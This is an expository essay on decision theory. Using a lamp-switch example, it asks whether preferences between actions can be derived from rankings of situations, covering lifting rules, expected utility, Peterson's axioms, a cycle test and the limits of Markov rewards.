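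Actions in the lamp example can be named by a single result, whether the lamp ends up on or off. Let "have the lamp lit" name whatever leaves the lamp on, which is pressing when the lamp is off and waiting when it is on. Let "have the lamp dark" name whatever leaves it off. An agent that ranks "have the lamp lit" above "have the lamp dark" has a fixed preference between two actions, and it will turn the light on and keep it on. A fixed ranking of actions can therefore express "I want the light on", but only because the names of the actions include the two situations, lit and dark.

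*Language-based Decisions* builds a formal theory from such names. For a sentence p, do(p) is the action of making p true. Do(true) amounts to doing nothing, since "true" already holds. Actions can also be conditional, with the form "if q then do(p) else do(r)". In the paper's main example, a policy-maker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15 compares do(the minimum wage is $15) with do(true). She could also consider raising it only if the economy is healthy.

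The difficulty is that do(p) leaves open what else will be true, such as whether businesses will close after the rise. The paper's solution comes from Robert Stalnaker's work on counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be true if something else were true. From each state, do(p) leads to the closest state in which p is true. Which state is closest depends on the agent's view of the world.

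Suppose two officials both know that the wage is now low and that all businesses are open. They also agree on the value of the possible results:

- a $15 wage with all businesses open is worth 3;
- the present state is worth 2;
- a $15 wage with some businesses closed is worth 1.

For the first official, the closest state with a $15 wage is one where all the businesses stay open. She expects a value of 3 from raising the wage and 2 from doing nothing, so she prefers to raise it. For the second official, the closest such state is one where some businesses have closed. He expects a value of 1 from raising the wage and 2 from doing nothing, so he prefers to do nothing. The officials rank the two actions in opposite orders, although they rank the situations identically and agree about the current facts.

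An observer could find the source of the disagreement from preferences alone by asking each official to compare "make the wage $15" with "make the wage $15 with all businesses open". The first official is indifferent because she takes them to be the same thing. The second prefers the longer version, and is indifferent only between "make the wage $15" and "make the wage $15 with some businesses closed". The paper constructs closeness from such indifferences. From a given starting state, a complete description A is at least as close as B if the agent is indifferent between making "A or B" true and making A true.

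The paper's main result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences meeting certain conditions can be described by probabilities and utilities. The agent must be able to compare any two actions, and its preferences must meet four further conditions. These include that making p true where p already holds is as good as doing nothing, that from any fully described starting state a vague action is as good as one of its more precise versions, and that closeness is transitive.

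The fourth condition, cancellation, takes longer to explain. Consider two pairs of actions:

- "make tea if it's raining, otherwise coffee" and "make coffee if it's raining, otherwise tea";
- "make tea" and "make coffee".

Call the actions in the first pair A and B, and those in the second pair C and D. Whatever the weather, each pair contains one instruction to make tea and one to make coffee, so cancellation treats the pairs as equally good overall. This means that if A is at least as good as C, then D must be at least as good as B. That is reasonable here because the actions in each comparison differ only in whether they call for coffee or tea on a dry day.

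For any preferences that meet these conditions, the theorem provides states ω, probabilities π, utilities u and a measure of closeness such that, for any two actions α and β,

α ≽ β exactly when Σ π(ω) · u(α(ω)) ≥ Σ π(ω) · u(β(ω)),

where α(ω) is the state that α leads to from ω. In words, the agent prefers whichever action has the higher average utility, weighted by probability. The theorem doesn't prove that the agent has these states in mind, only that its preferences are as they would be if it did.

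This partly answers the worry, because nobody has to list the situations in advance. The proof starts with preferences between described actions and constructs the states from them. But the descriptions are made of sentences about how things are, so stating the agent's preferences still requires mentioning facts about situations, though not whole situations.

Each state in the proof records how things are now and how they were before the action. The paper calls this a technical manoeuvre, and it makes the theorem more general. Suppose an agent always likes to switch the lamp, whichever way it is set. No ranking of "on" and "off" could represent this preference. But the agent's preferences meet all four conditions, and the theorem represents them by giving a higher utility to "on, and was off" and "off, and was on" than to the two states in which nothing has changed. So the theorem doesn't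 show that an agent with orderly preferences between described actions cares only about how things end up.

*Sequential Language-based Decisions* (Bjorndahl and Halpern, 2023) extends the theory to plans with several steps. One example compares walking to a café and then calling a friend if it is open with calling first and calling back if the café turns out to be closed. Another compares ringing a doorbell once with ringing again if nobody answers. Plans with several steps help with the choice between the wood and the bricks. "Take the wood, then light a fire" and "take the bricks, then build a wall" are each a single plan, so a ranking of plans doesn't need a separate statement of what the customer intends to do with her purchase.

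The extended theorem requires only that preferences be complete and transitive and satisfy a version of cancellation. That version makes the agent indifferent between logically equivalent descriptions, so the agent can't prefer "make it false that the lamp is off and the window is shut" to "make it true that the lamp is on or the window is open". Real people might well respond differently to the two wordings. Bjorndahl and Halpern admit that cancellation isn't particularly intuitive, and they would like to break it into simpler conditions.

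### Adding an index or a condition

Someone who wants to rank actions named independently of their results has two main replies to the worry. One is to index the ranking by situation, as with the lamp agent's press ≻<sub>off</sub> wait and wait ≻<sub>on</sub> press. These rankings state the agent's standing preference exactly, without comparing one situation with another. This reply therefore rebuts the claim that we can't state everyday preferences between actions without ranking situations. But anyone who gives it concedes the weaker claim that we can't state them without mentioning situations.

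A preference between actions can be stated using only the facts about the situation that it depends on. In a conditional preference network, a format used in computer science, a table ranks the options for each combination of those facts. If a model describes ten yes-or-no facts and someone's choice between two actions depends on two of them, her table has four rows instead of 1,024.

The wood and the bricks are harder to index because the row that applies to a customer depends on whether she intends to light a fire or build a shelter. She already has this intention, so the index can include it without referring to later events. But we can specify the intention only by describing what she intends to bring about. The index therefore includes a result as something she intends, even though nothing in the table implies that it will occur.

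The other reply is to write the condition into the action. With two situations and two actions, there are four conditional actions: always press, always wait, press only if the lamp is off, and press only if it is on. An agent that ranks "press only if the lamp is off" first in a fixed ranking will turn the lamp on and keep it on. The ranking needs no index, but "if the lamp is off" refers to the situation as plainly as a subscript does, so this reply also concedes that stating the preference requires mentioning situations.

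The conditional ranking also contains more information than the index. There are 75 ways to rank four conditional actions, with ties allowed, but only nine indexed preferences for the lamp. The index leaves some comparisons open, such as "always press" against "always wait". For the agent that wants light, each is better in one of the two situations, so to rank them overall the agent would have to consider how likely the lamp is to be off, or how much the light matters in each case.

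We can recover the situation index by comparing conditional actions that differ in only one situation. "Press if the lamp is off, otherwise wait" and "always wait" differ only when the lamp is off, so ranking the first above the second amounts to press ≻<sub>off</sub> wait. *Language-based Decisions* defines preference under a condition this way, with the agent doing nothing when the condition fails. Cancellation ensures that the preference would be the same if the agent did something else instead.

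Neither reply specifies what the actions bring about, which was the other half of the first premise. After the electrician's rewiring, an agent that still ranks "press only if the lamp is off" highest will press when the lamp is off, and the lamp will stay off. "Have the lamp lit" still correctly describes what an agent that wants light prefers, but it now means waiting when the lamp is off and pressing when it is on. The agent can't act on this preference until it finds out which movement leaves the lamp on.

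## Deriving preferences between actions from preferences between the resulting situations

For the agent that wants light, a preference for on over off and the table of transitions together determined when to press. Any other ranking of situations determines a preference between actions in the same way, as long as the agent knows which single situation each action leads to.

The derivation gets harder when the agent doesn't know which situation an action will lead to. It then has to compare sets of possible situations. If it knows how probable each situation is, it also needs to know how much better one is than another.

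### One certain result

Write r(a, s) for the situation that results when the agent does action a in situation s. The reduction rule is then

a ≻<sub>s</sub> b exactly when r(a, s) ≻ r(b, s).

This rule uses McCarthy's equivalence in one direction. We find the situation that results from each action, compare those situations, and rank the actions in the same order. The lamp's two situations can be ranked in three ways, and the rule derives an indexed action preference from each ranking.

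| Ranking of situations | When the lamp is off | When the lamp is on |
|---|---|---|
| on ≻ off | press ≻ wait | wait ≻ press |
| off ≻ on | wait ≻ press | press ≻ wait |
| on ~ off | press ~ wait | press ~ wait |

If the ranking of situations is complete and transitive, so is the derived ranking of actions in each situation, because comparing two actions amounts to comparing the situations they lead to. The rule produces only three of the nine indexed preferences possible for the lamp, and these do not include the preference of the agent that presses because it likes the click.

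An agent that uses the rule doesn't need new preferences when it gets new actions. Suppose someone fits the lamp with a cord that always turns it off. An agent that prefers on to off can rank pulling the cord as soon as it learns what the cord does. When the lamp is off, the agent is indifferent between pulling and waiting, and prefers pressing to both. It prefers waiting when the lamp is on, and is indifferent between pulling and pressing.

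The modeller still has to decide when to evaluate the result. Suppose an old bulb gives a dim light, and replacing it requires switching the lamp off first. The agent prefers bright to dim and dim to dark. If it looks only one step ahead, it compares the dim light from waiting with the darkness from switching off, so it waits and never gets a bright light. If it compares whole plans by their final situations, it prefers "switch off, change the bulb, switch on" to "wait". Both cases use the same rule, but in the second, r gives the result of a plan rather than a single action.

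### Several possible results

Now suppose there is no spare bulb, and the lamp has a button that raises the current. Pressing it will either make the light bright or blow the bulb and leave the room dark, and the agent has no idea how likely either result is. Waiting will leave the light dim. The agent's ranking is still bright ≻ dim ≻ dark, but the reduction rule no longer applies, because r(press, dim) isn't a single situation. The agent has to compare the set {bright, dark} with {dim}.

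A lifting rule turns a ranking of single situations into a ranking of sets of situations. Here are the main lifting rules, with what each implies about the button.

| Lifting rule | Set A ranks above set B when | Press or wait? |
|---|---|---|
| every result better | every situation in A is better than every situation in B | no preference |
| best against best | the best situation in A is better than the best in B | press |
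| worst against worst | the worst situation in A is better than the worst in B | wait |

The first rule doesn't rank the two sets, which is different from being indifferent between them. Pressing isn't better than waiting, since dark is worse than dim, and waiting isn't better than pressing, since dim is worse than bright.

The other two rules are maximax (or maxmax), which picks the action with the greatest potential gain, and maximin (or maxmin), which picks the one with the smallest potential loss. Martin Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* includes both among the rules for decisions under ignorance, where the agent has no probabilities to use. *A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes* (2021) describes them as ways to choose when the agent's preference over outcomes is only an ordering, with no utility function.

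Each of these rules considers only one end of the set, which produces some odd ties. Pressing leads to bright or dark, while smashing the bulb is certain to lead to dark. Comparing worst against worst ties these two actions, though pressing can't turn out worse and may turn out better. Comparing best against best ties pressing with an action that is certain to make the light bright, though pressing may turn out worse.

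We can avoid both ties by ranking action A at least as high as action B only if A's best result is at least as good as B's best and A's worst is at least as good as B's worst. Logicians call this the Egli-Milner order, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Shi and Sun introduced it to preference logic in 2021. It correctly ranks pressing above smashing the bulb and below a sure bright light. But it doesn't rank two actions when one has both the better best result and the worse worst result, as pressing does compared with waiting.

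A set of results can also leave out something the agent knows. Suppose a lamp has four levels of brightness, from 0 to 3. If its wiring is sound, pressing gives level 3 and waiting gives level 2. If its wiring is faulty, pressing gives level 1 and waiting gives level 0. Pressing gives more light either way, so an agent that prefers more light should press, even if it doesn't know the state of the wiring. This reasoning is called dominance, and it is also on Peterson's list. But the sets are {3, 1} for pressing and {2, 0} for waiting, and the "every result better" rule doesn't rank them, because level 1 is worse than level 2. The sets omit the fact that pressing gives level 1 only when waiting would give level 0.

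In the case of the old bulb, the ranking of situations and the transitions don't determine a ranking of actions. That also requires a lifting rule, which describes how the agent deals with not knowing what an action will do. Two people can agree that bright is better than dim and dim is better than dark, and agree about what the button might do, yet one may press it while the other waits. It would be wrong to infer from this that they like different amounts of light.

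### Situations in place of goals

Zhisheng Huang, Michael Masuch and Laszlo Polos used the "every result better" rule in ALX, a family of logics they developed in the 1990s to formalize social science theories, especially theories of organizations. *Logics for Agents with Bounded Rationality* (Huang, 1994) takes its account of choice from the economist Herbert Simon. Unlike a perfectly rational agent, Simon's boundedly rational agent may not know all its possible actions or exactly where they lead, and may not have a complete ranking of the results.

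In ALX, an action takes the agent from one complete situation to others, and a preference compares two states of affairs, such as having an orange and having an apple. Each state of affairs corresponds to the set of situations in which it holds, so the logic needs a lifting rule, which extends comparisons between situations to comparisons between sets of them. Huang ranks one set above another only if neither is empty and every situation in the first is better than every situation in the second. If empty sets were allowed, an impossible state of affairs would count as both better and worse than everything, because its set contains no situation that could be a counterexample.

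People would have hardly any preferences if this rule were applied to all conceivable situations. Huang therefore distinguishes four kinds of preference by how many situations the agent has to compare.

- An *absolute* preference compares every situation in which only the first state of affairs holds with every situation in which only the second does. Huang finds it hard to think of examples.
- A preference *ceteris paribus*, like the one for the raincoat over the umbrella, has to hold from every starting point, with as little else changed as possible. Someone who prefers flu to cancer in this sense must still prefer it in a world where cancer has a perfect cure and flu is fatal.
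- A *conditional* preference also has to hold from every starting point, but it compares only situations that meet some condition, such as there being no cure for cancer.
- An *actual* preference compares only the situations closest to the one the agent is in now, as when someone would like a banana right now but may want an orange after eating it.

Even actual preferences don't always settle which action an agent prefers. Suppose that the closest situations in which a traveller takes a taxi include one where she arrives early and one where she is stuck in traffic, while the bus is sure to arrive on time. ALX then gives her no preference between the taxi and the bus. That may be the right result for a logic of bounded rationality, which doesn't assume that agents can compare everything, but she still has to choose one of them.

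Huang also leaves transitivity out of his basic axioms for these preferences, although his ranking of single situations is transitive. "Apples over pears" compares having an apple and no pear with having a pear and no apple. "Pears over plums" compares having a pear and no plum with having a plum and no pear. The two comparisons may involve different pear situations, so these preferences don't by themselves imply a preference for apples over plums.

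In ALX, the agent ranks situations and never ranks actions. It derives new preferences from the ones it has, chooses as goals situations that it prefers and doesn't believe are unreachable, and then plans a sequence of actions to reach them. Huang remarks that for an agent with perfect knowledge, making decisions amounts to planning a route to the best situation it can reach.

Huang and his co-authors start from preferences mostly because they object to starting from goals, as other logics of action did. In *A preference logic for rational actions* (1996), Huang, Masuch and Polos object that what counts as a goal usually depends on context, which statements of goals usually leave out. In *ALX, an Action Logic for Agents with Bounded Rationality* (1996), they add that the rival logics make every logical truth one of the agent's goals, along with everything that follows from a goal. In Huang's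 example of the second problem, someone wants to have her teeth repaired, and if toothache is a consequence of the repair, it becomes one of her goals. ALX avoids the second problem because wanting a situation doesn't commit the agent to wanting each thing that is true in it.

None of this is an argument against ranking actions. Huang mainly follows von Wright in assuming that most preferences, if not all, can be restated as preferences between states of affairs. He restates "I prefer taking a taxi to taking the bus" as a preference for the state in which I am taking a taxi over the state in which I am taking the bus. This restatement keeps the action as a fact about the situation, whereas the reduction rule would compare the situations that result from taking the taxi and taking the bus.

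### Results with probabilities

Suppose the agent finds out that raising the current blows the old bulb half the time. It can now weigh the possible results by how probable they are, using a utility function u. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities:

EU<sub>s</sub>(a) = Σ P(t | a, s) · u(t),

where the sum runs over the possible results t, and P(t | a, s) is the probability that doing a in s leads to t. The rule is to prefer the action with the higher expected utility. If every action has one certain result, this gives the same answers as the reduction rule.

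Let bright be worth 10, dim 6 and dark 0. Pressing has an expected utility of ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and waiting has 6, so the agent waits. Now let dim be worth 2 and keep the other values the same. Pressing still has an expected utility of 5, but waiting now has 2, so the agent presses. The agent's preference between the actions has reversed, although the button, the odds and its ranking of the three situations haven't changed. So even when the agent knows all the probabilities, its ranking of situations doesn't determine its ranking of actions.

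What the ranking leaves out here is how far up dim lies on the way from dark to bright. Pressing is better exactly when the probability of bright is greater than

(u(dim) − u(dark)) / (u(bright) − u(dark)).

When dim has a utility of 6, the threshold is 60 per cent, and when it has a utility of 2, the threshold is 20 per cent. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, does not change the threshold. Other changes can move it, even if they preserve the order of the utilities. For example, squaring 10, 6 and 0 gives 100, 36 and 0, so pressing now has a higher expected utility (50) than waiting (36).

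In ordinary decisions too, someone's ranking of the outcomes may not determine which action she should choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces expected utility with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. She would rather not carry it in the sun, but would rather have it if it rains. Whether she should take it also depends on how strong these preferences are and how likely rain is. If having the umbrella in the rain is four units better than not having it, and carrying it in the sun is one unit worse than leaving it at home, she should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 20 per cent. If having it in the rain is only one unit better, the chance must be above 50 per cent.

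A ranking of situations alone can still determine some preferences between risky actions. Suppose another lamp has a newer bulb, which blows in only three presses out of ten. The agent should prefer pressing the button on that lamp to pressing the one with the old bulb, whatever utilities it assigns to bright, dim and dark, because the newer bulb moves some of the probability from the worst situation to the best. In general, if one action is at least as likely as another to lead to each situation in the ranking or a better one, its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function that fits the ranking. When neither action meets this condition, the agent's preference depends on the sizes of the utility gaps between situations.

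### Where the numbers come from

The usual way to measure these gaps is to offer the agent gambles. We ask what probability of bright would make the agent indifferent between pressing and waiting. If the answer is 60 per cent, then dim is worth 6 on a scale from 0 for dark to 10 for bright.

But to answer this question, the agent has to compare two actions. The derivation therefore starts from a preference between actions as well as preferences between situations. Expected utility still has content, since the answer about one gamble helps predict choices between many others.

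In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran says that the orthodox view, which he finds in Savage and in the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, treats preferences between acts with uncertain outcomes as fundamental. A representation theorem then supplies the probabilities and utilities. The *Decision Theory FAQ* reports that many people find it odd to define utility this way. An agent who thought that every act had a single outcome, known with certainty, could still prefer some outcomes to others, so it seems that a definition of utility should start with preferences between outcomes.

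Peterson agrees with the complaint, and one section of his textbook has the title "Do Bayesians Put the Cart Before the Horse?" Peterson (2004), in *From Outcomes to Acts*, reverses the order. He calls the standard approach *ex post*, because the utilities come after the preferences between risky acts, and his own approach *ex ante*. In his approach the agent assigns probabilities and utilities to outcomes first, and the axioms then have to show that the utility of an act is the expected utility of its outcomes. By one reader's count, the 2004 paper has six axioms, the first of which says little more than that the agent can state its problem. The later version in Peterson's textbook has four, which in the terms used here are roughly these:

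1. If all the possible results of an action have utility u, the action has utility u.
2. If one action has a better result than another whatever the circumstances, it has a higher utility. If their results are equally good whatever the circumstances, so are the actions.
3. We can redescribe any decision so that all the possible circumstances are equally probable, without changing the utility of any action.
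4. If two results are equally probable and the better one gets slightly worse, some improvement in the other makes up for it, so that the utility of the action stays the same.

We can apply the axioms to the old bulb, where pressing leads to 10 or 0 with equal probability. By the fourth axiom, we can lower the 10 to 9 and raise the 0 to 1 without changing the utility of pressing, provided that a one-unit gain makes up for a one-unit loss. We can repeat this until both results have utility 5. By the first axiom, the action then has utility 5, which is its expected utility. The third axiom extends the method to uneven odds. For the newer bulb, we divide the possible circumstances into ten equally probable ones, seven worth 10 and three worth 0, and shift utility between them in the same way until all ten are worth 7. The second axiom ensures that the utility of an action depends only on how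 good its results are in each circumstance, and rises when they all get better.

The derivation depends almost entirely on the fourth axiom, and the objections start there. One reader of *A novel approach to axiomatic decision theory*, a LessWrong post asking for opinions on Peterson's axioms, replied that the fourth looked circular. It lets us shift utility between equally probable results as long as the total stays the same, which seems to assume what we are trying to prove, that the total is what matters.

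The axiom itself requires only that *some* improvement makes up for the loss. One unit for one unit follows if we also assume a constant rate of exchange. Suppose that when the better of two equally probable results is lowered by one unit, raising the other by k units always makes up for it. Consider an action with three equally probable results, worth 10, 6 and 0. We can lower the 10 to 9 and add k to the 0. Or we can lower the 10 to 9, add k to the 6, then take that k away again and add k × k to the 0. Both ways leave the action as good as it was, with the first two results at 9 and 6, so the third result must also be the same. Therefore k = k × k, and k is 1.

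But a cautious agent has no reason to accept a constant rate. An agent that judges an action by its worst result gives pressing a utility of 0 before the first trade and 1 after it, when the results are 9 and 1, so it sees the trade as an improvement. An agent that only gives bad results some extra weight would also reject the constant rate. So the axiom doesn't quite restate the conclusion, but people who doubt the expected utility rule because it makes no allowance for caution will doubt the axiom for the same reason.

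The publisher's description of Peterson's 2008 book, *Non-Bayesian Decision Theory*, advertises that his derivation doesn't rely on the independence axiom, the most disputed axiom of the standard theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer A to B, you should also prefer a gamble between A and C to a gamble between B and C at the same odds. Peterson doesn't assume independence, but it follows from the expected utility rule, so any axioms strong enough to prove the rule, including his, also prove independence. His derivation will therefore help only someone who finds his fourth axiom more obvious than independence.

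Peterson thinks the change of direction matters in practice. His example is a forty-year-old woman who wants advice on whether to divorce her husband. On the standard approach, he says, she first has to state her preferences over a very large set of risky acts, including the divorce itself, and she may do as she likes as long as those preferences are consistent. On his approach, she assigns utilities and probabilities to what might happen and uses them to work out what to do. The LessWrong post agrees with this argument, since an agent that can already state its preferences between acts doesn't need advice about which to choose.

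A commenter on the post replied that, under the standard approach, the woman can state her preferences about simple cases, where she is sure of them, and use the resulting utilities to work out the hard one. That seems right, and it makes the practical difference much smaller than Peterson suggests. He also pointed out that both theories take beliefs and values as inputs and give decisions as outputs, while the hard part is finding out what someone's beliefs and values are. Beliefs and values can also be consistent without being sensible, and he mentioned an attempt to calculate an optimal diet that prescribed 500 gallons of vinegar a day.

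In the 2008 book, Peterson proposes finding the utilities from the agent's uncertainty about its own choices. If I think I am twice as likely to choose salmon as tuna, salmon has twice the utility of tuna for me. But I am often certain what I would choose. I would always take $30 over $20, for example, so that choice gives no ratio between their utilities. Peterson therefore compares both sums with something I am less sure about, such as a treasured photo. If the photo has a utility of 1, and I would take $20 over it with probability ¼, $30 with probability ½ and $40 with probability ¾, the three sums have utilities of ⅓, 1 and 3.

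Another commenter on the post objected that these numbers contradict the choice we started from. If $30 has three times the utility of $20, I should expect to choose it only three times out of four, but I was certain I would choose it. One reply was that Peterson only derives utilities from probabilities and never has to derive probabilities from utilities. The commenter then changed the example so that I am 99 per cent sure of taking the $30. By direct comparison, $30 now has 99 times the utility of $20, but by comparison through the photo it still has three times the utility. The method would give consistent answers if I were certain or 75 per cent sure, but not in between, and it is hard to see why anyone's expectations should fit that pattern.

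This objection applies to the way Peterson measures utilities, and his derivation of the expected utility rule could still hold if the utilities were measured another way. The post's author knew of no published rebuttal of the 2004 paper. But the photo method also relies on choices the agent expects to make. It uses them to measure the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, though it avoids gambles and so doesn't need preferences between risky acts.

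## Preferences between actions that no ranking of situations reproduces

When each action has one certain result, the reduction rule turns any ranking of situations into preferences between actions. But some preferences between actions can't be derived this way from any ranking. This happens when an agent prefers one of two actions that have the same result, or when its preferences in different situations imply conflicting rankings of the results.

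### Two actions with one result

Suppose an agent can press the lamp's button with its left or right hand, and prefers to use its left. When the lamp is off, pressing with either hand leads to the same situation, on. Deriving left ≻<sub>off</sub> right from a ranking of situations would require on to be better than itself, which is impossible. So every ranking of situations makes the agent indifferent between its hands, unless the modeller also records in the resulting situation which hand pressed the button.

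Such preferences are common. Someone may prefer one of two equally quick routes home because it passes the river. If the model describes only where she is when she arrives, both routes lead to the same situation, so no ranking of situations can account for her preference.

### Pressing in every situation

The agent that always prefers pressing to waiting has a different problem, since the two actions never have the same result from the same start. When the lamp is off, pressing turns it on and waiting leaves it off, so the agent's preference requires on ≻ off. When the lamp is on, pressing turns it off and waiting leaves it on, so the same preference requires off ≻ on. A ranking can meet either requirement but not both.

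If we leave out ties, the lamp allows four indexed action preferences, two of which come from a ranking of situations.

| Action preference | Required when off | Required when on | Ranking that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| press when off, wait when on | on ≻ off | on ≻ off | on ≻ off |
| wait when off, press when on | off ≻ on | off ≻ on | off ≻ on |
| always press | on ≻ off | off ≻ on | none |
| always wait | off ≻ on | on ≻ off | none |

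No single ranking of the two situations expresses the preferences of an agent that always waits, because it prefers darkness to light when the lamp is off and light to darkness when the lamp is on. Its preference is about whether the lamp changes. This failure is perhaps the more surprising one, since the agent sounds content with things as they are.

### A test for any number of situations

Conflicts can be harder to spot when there are more situations. Suppose another lamp shines red, green or blue, and pressing its button changes it from red to green, from green to blue, and from blue back to red. An agent always prefers pressing to waiting. To reproduce this preference, a ranking of situations needs green ≻ red when the lamp is red, blue ≻ green when it is green, and red ≻ blue when it is blue. A ranking can satisfy any two of these requirements, but not all three.

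We can test for such conflicts by drawing a diagram with a dot for each situation. Whenever the agent prefers action a to action b in some situation s, we draw an arrow from the result of a to the result of b:

if a ≻<sub>s</sub> b, draw r(a, s) → r(b, s).

If the agent's preferences are strict and the number of situations is finite, a ranking of situations reproduces them if and only if the arrows form no cycle, meaning that following them never leads from a dot back to itself. A cycle can have any length. The three colours give a cycle of three arrows, green → red → blue → green. The ordinary lamp and the agent that always presses give a cycle of two, on → off → on. The agent that prefers its left hand gives a cycle of one, an arrow from on back to on.

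A cycle rules out a ranking. If there were a ranking, every arrow would run from a better situation to a worse one, so following the arrows would always take us down the ranking and never back to where we started.

The other half of the proof constructs a ranking when there is no cycle.

1. Some situation has no arrow pointing to it. Otherwise we could follow arrows backwards for ever, and with finitely many situations we would eventually revisit one, which would make a cycle.
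2. Put that situation at the top of the ranking and delete it along with its arrows.
3. The remaining arrows still form no cycle, so we can repeat these steps until no situations are left.

Every arrow then runs from a higher situation to a lower one, so whenever the agent prefers a to b, the result of a ranks above the result of b. Conversely, if the result of a ranks above the result of b, the agent can't prefer b to a, because that would give an arrow pointing up the ranking. Since there are no ties, it must prefer a to b.

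Suppose the agent with the coloured lamp presses when the light is red or green but waits when it is blue. The arrows are now green → red, blue → green and blue → red. No arrow points to blue, so the ranking is blue, green, red, and the agent behaves exactly as if it wanted blue light.

With pressing and waiting as the only actions, the coloured lamp allows eight strict action preferences. Six pass the test, while "always press" and "always wait" fail. If the button stepped through ten colours in a circle, 1,022 of 1,024 would pass.

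Whether a ranking of situations can reproduce fixed preferences depends on the actions. Suppose the lamp instead has a red, a green and a blue button, each of which sets its own colour. Each of the three situations allows six strict rankings of the buttons, so there are 216 possible tables. All three colours are possible results from every situation, so two rows that disagree about any pair of buttons produce a cycle. Rankings of situations can therefore reproduce only the six tables whose rows all agree, which are the fixed preferences.

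An agent's preferences can pass the test even if the agent doesn't like the situations in the order the ranking gives. The agent with a dim old bulb and a spare, for example, prefers bright light to dim and dim light to darkness. If it plans ahead, it prefers each step of replacing the bulb to waiting: switching off the dim light, changing the bulb in the dark, and switching the light back on. These preferences pass the test, but the ranking that reproduces them puts both dark situations above the dim one, because it orders situations by what the agent can get to from them.

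A planner may value each situation by the best course of events it can bring about from there. If this value depends only on the situation, ranking situations by it also reproduces the planner's preferences between actions, so those preferences form no cycle. We therefore can't explain cyclic preferences by supposing that an agent dislikes some results in themselves but values them as steps towards better ones.

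### Ties and gaps

If the agent is indifferent between two actions, their results must tie in the ranking. We add this to the diagram as a plain line between the two results, which can be followed in either direction. A ranking then exists exactly when no round trip includes an arrow. This follows from merging each group of situations connected by lines into a single dot and applying the original test to the resulting diagram.

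Under the new test, four more preferences in the lamp example fail. Suppose an agent prefers pressing when the lamp is off but doesn't care what it does when the lamp is on. This gives an arrow from on to off and a line between them. We can follow the arrow and return along the line, so no ranking reproduces these preferences. The other three cases also combine a strict preference in one situation with indifference in the other. In total, six preferences fail, leaving only the three that the reduction rule derived earlier.

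Indifference can also remove a failure. If the agent with two hands doesn't care which one it uses, the line from "on" to itself represents only indifference, which a ranking can reproduce.

A ranking of situations can't reproduce cyclic preferences between actions even if it leaves some pairs of situations uncompared. Van Benthem and Liu (2007), in *Dynamic logic of preference upgrade*, allow such gaps because an agent may have no means of comparing every two possible worlds. But each step in a cycle still requires a strict preference between two situations, and transitivity would still make some situation better than itself.

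If preferences don't have to be transitive, the rule can account for some of these cases. For example, an agent that always presses the button on the coloured lamp could prefer green to red, red to blue and blue to green. The rule still can't account for an agent that always presses the button on the ordinary lamp. That agent would need both on ≻ off and off ≻ on, which the definition of strict preference rules out whether or not preferences are transitive.

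### Agents with both kinds of preference

So far we have looked for a ranking of situations that accounts for all of an agent's preferences between actions. An agent might instead have a ranking of situations and some separate preferences between actions. The two are consistent if the agent never strictly prefers an action that leads to a situation it ranks lower.

An agent that wants light and prefers to press with its left hand is consistent in this sense. Its ranking of situations determines when it presses, and its preference between hands only breaks a tie. But wanting light is inconsistent with always preferring to press, because pressing turns the lamp off when it is already on.

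Consistency with a ranking of situations is much easier to achieve than reduction to one. Every preference between actions is consistent with complete indifference between situations, since no result is then worse than any other. Learning that an agent's action preferences are consistent with some ranking is therefore uninformative. We need to know whether they are consistent with the agent's actual ranking. If they aren't, the modeller also has to decide which preference takes precedence.

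Some formal systems include both kinds of preference. Son and Pontelli (2003), in *Reasoning about Actions and Planning with Preferences Using Prioritized Default Theory*, distinguish preferences between actions from preferences between final states, and encode both in a logic of prioritized default rules. Van Benthem and Liu work mostly with preferences between worlds. In their logic, someone who accepts the suggestion "Let's take a trip!" drops any preference for worlds in which she stays at home over worlds in which she travels. They then add preferences between events, and remark that planning may gradually introduce preferences over actions as ways of reaching a goal. Such preferences should be consistent with the ranking behind the goal, at least if the agent compares whole plans and correctly predicts their outcomes.

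### Whole policies

A policy specifies an action for every situation, as the lamp's four conditional actions do. In reinforcement learning, a designer usually conveys what she wants by giving the agent a numerical reward at each step. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted. Researchers call a reward Markov if it depends only on the current step.

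A Markov reward can depend on the action as well as the situation, so it can express more than a ranking of situations. A reward of 1 for pressing and 0 for waiting gives an agent that always presses. Adding a little extra for using the left hand gives an agent that prefers its left hand. So a Markov reward can reproduce both of the preferences from the start that a ranking of situations could not.

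But Markov rewards have limits too. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) consider three ways a designer, Alice, might define a task for a learning agent, Bob: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies or an ordering of histories. They prove that each kind includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

Their smallest example has only two states and two actions. Alice accepts the two policies that choose a different action in each state, and rejects the two that choose the same action in both. For instance, someone who has a drink every morning and every evening might want one tea and one coffee a day, accepting either order but rejecting two teas or two coffees.

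Let t and c be the rewards for tea and coffee in the evening. Preferring "tea, then coffee" to "tea, then tea" requires c > t, because the two policies differ only in the evening. Preferring "coffee, then tea" to "coffee, then coffee" requires t > c. Discounting doesn't resolve this contradiction, since it reduces both evening rewards by the same factor. The lamp example led to the same kind of contradiction, but about the ranking of on and off.

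The contradiction arises because a Markov reward for the evening drink can't depend on what the agent drank in the morning. Abel and colleagues note that any reward that makes both of Alice's acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. Changing the discount rate or the transitions doesn't prevent this.

Whether a Markov reward can express a preference also depends on whether Alice requires the acceptable policies to be equally good. Suppose the drinker accepts anything except two coffees. No Markov reward can make the other three policies equally good and two coffees worse. But if the acceptable policies only have to be better than the unacceptable one, Alice can give 1 for each tea and 0 for each coffee. Two teas then earn 2 a day, a tea and a coffee earn 1, and two coffees earn 0.

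Another example from the same paper resembles the agent with two hands. If the ordinary lamp starts switched off, "always wait" and "press only if the lamp is on" both leave it off forever. The two policies differ only in what they would do in a situation that never arises, so they earn the same reward, and Alice can't make one better than the other. The same problem affects the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position. A policy that moves left everywhere except in some square it never reaches earns the same reward as one that moves left everywhere.

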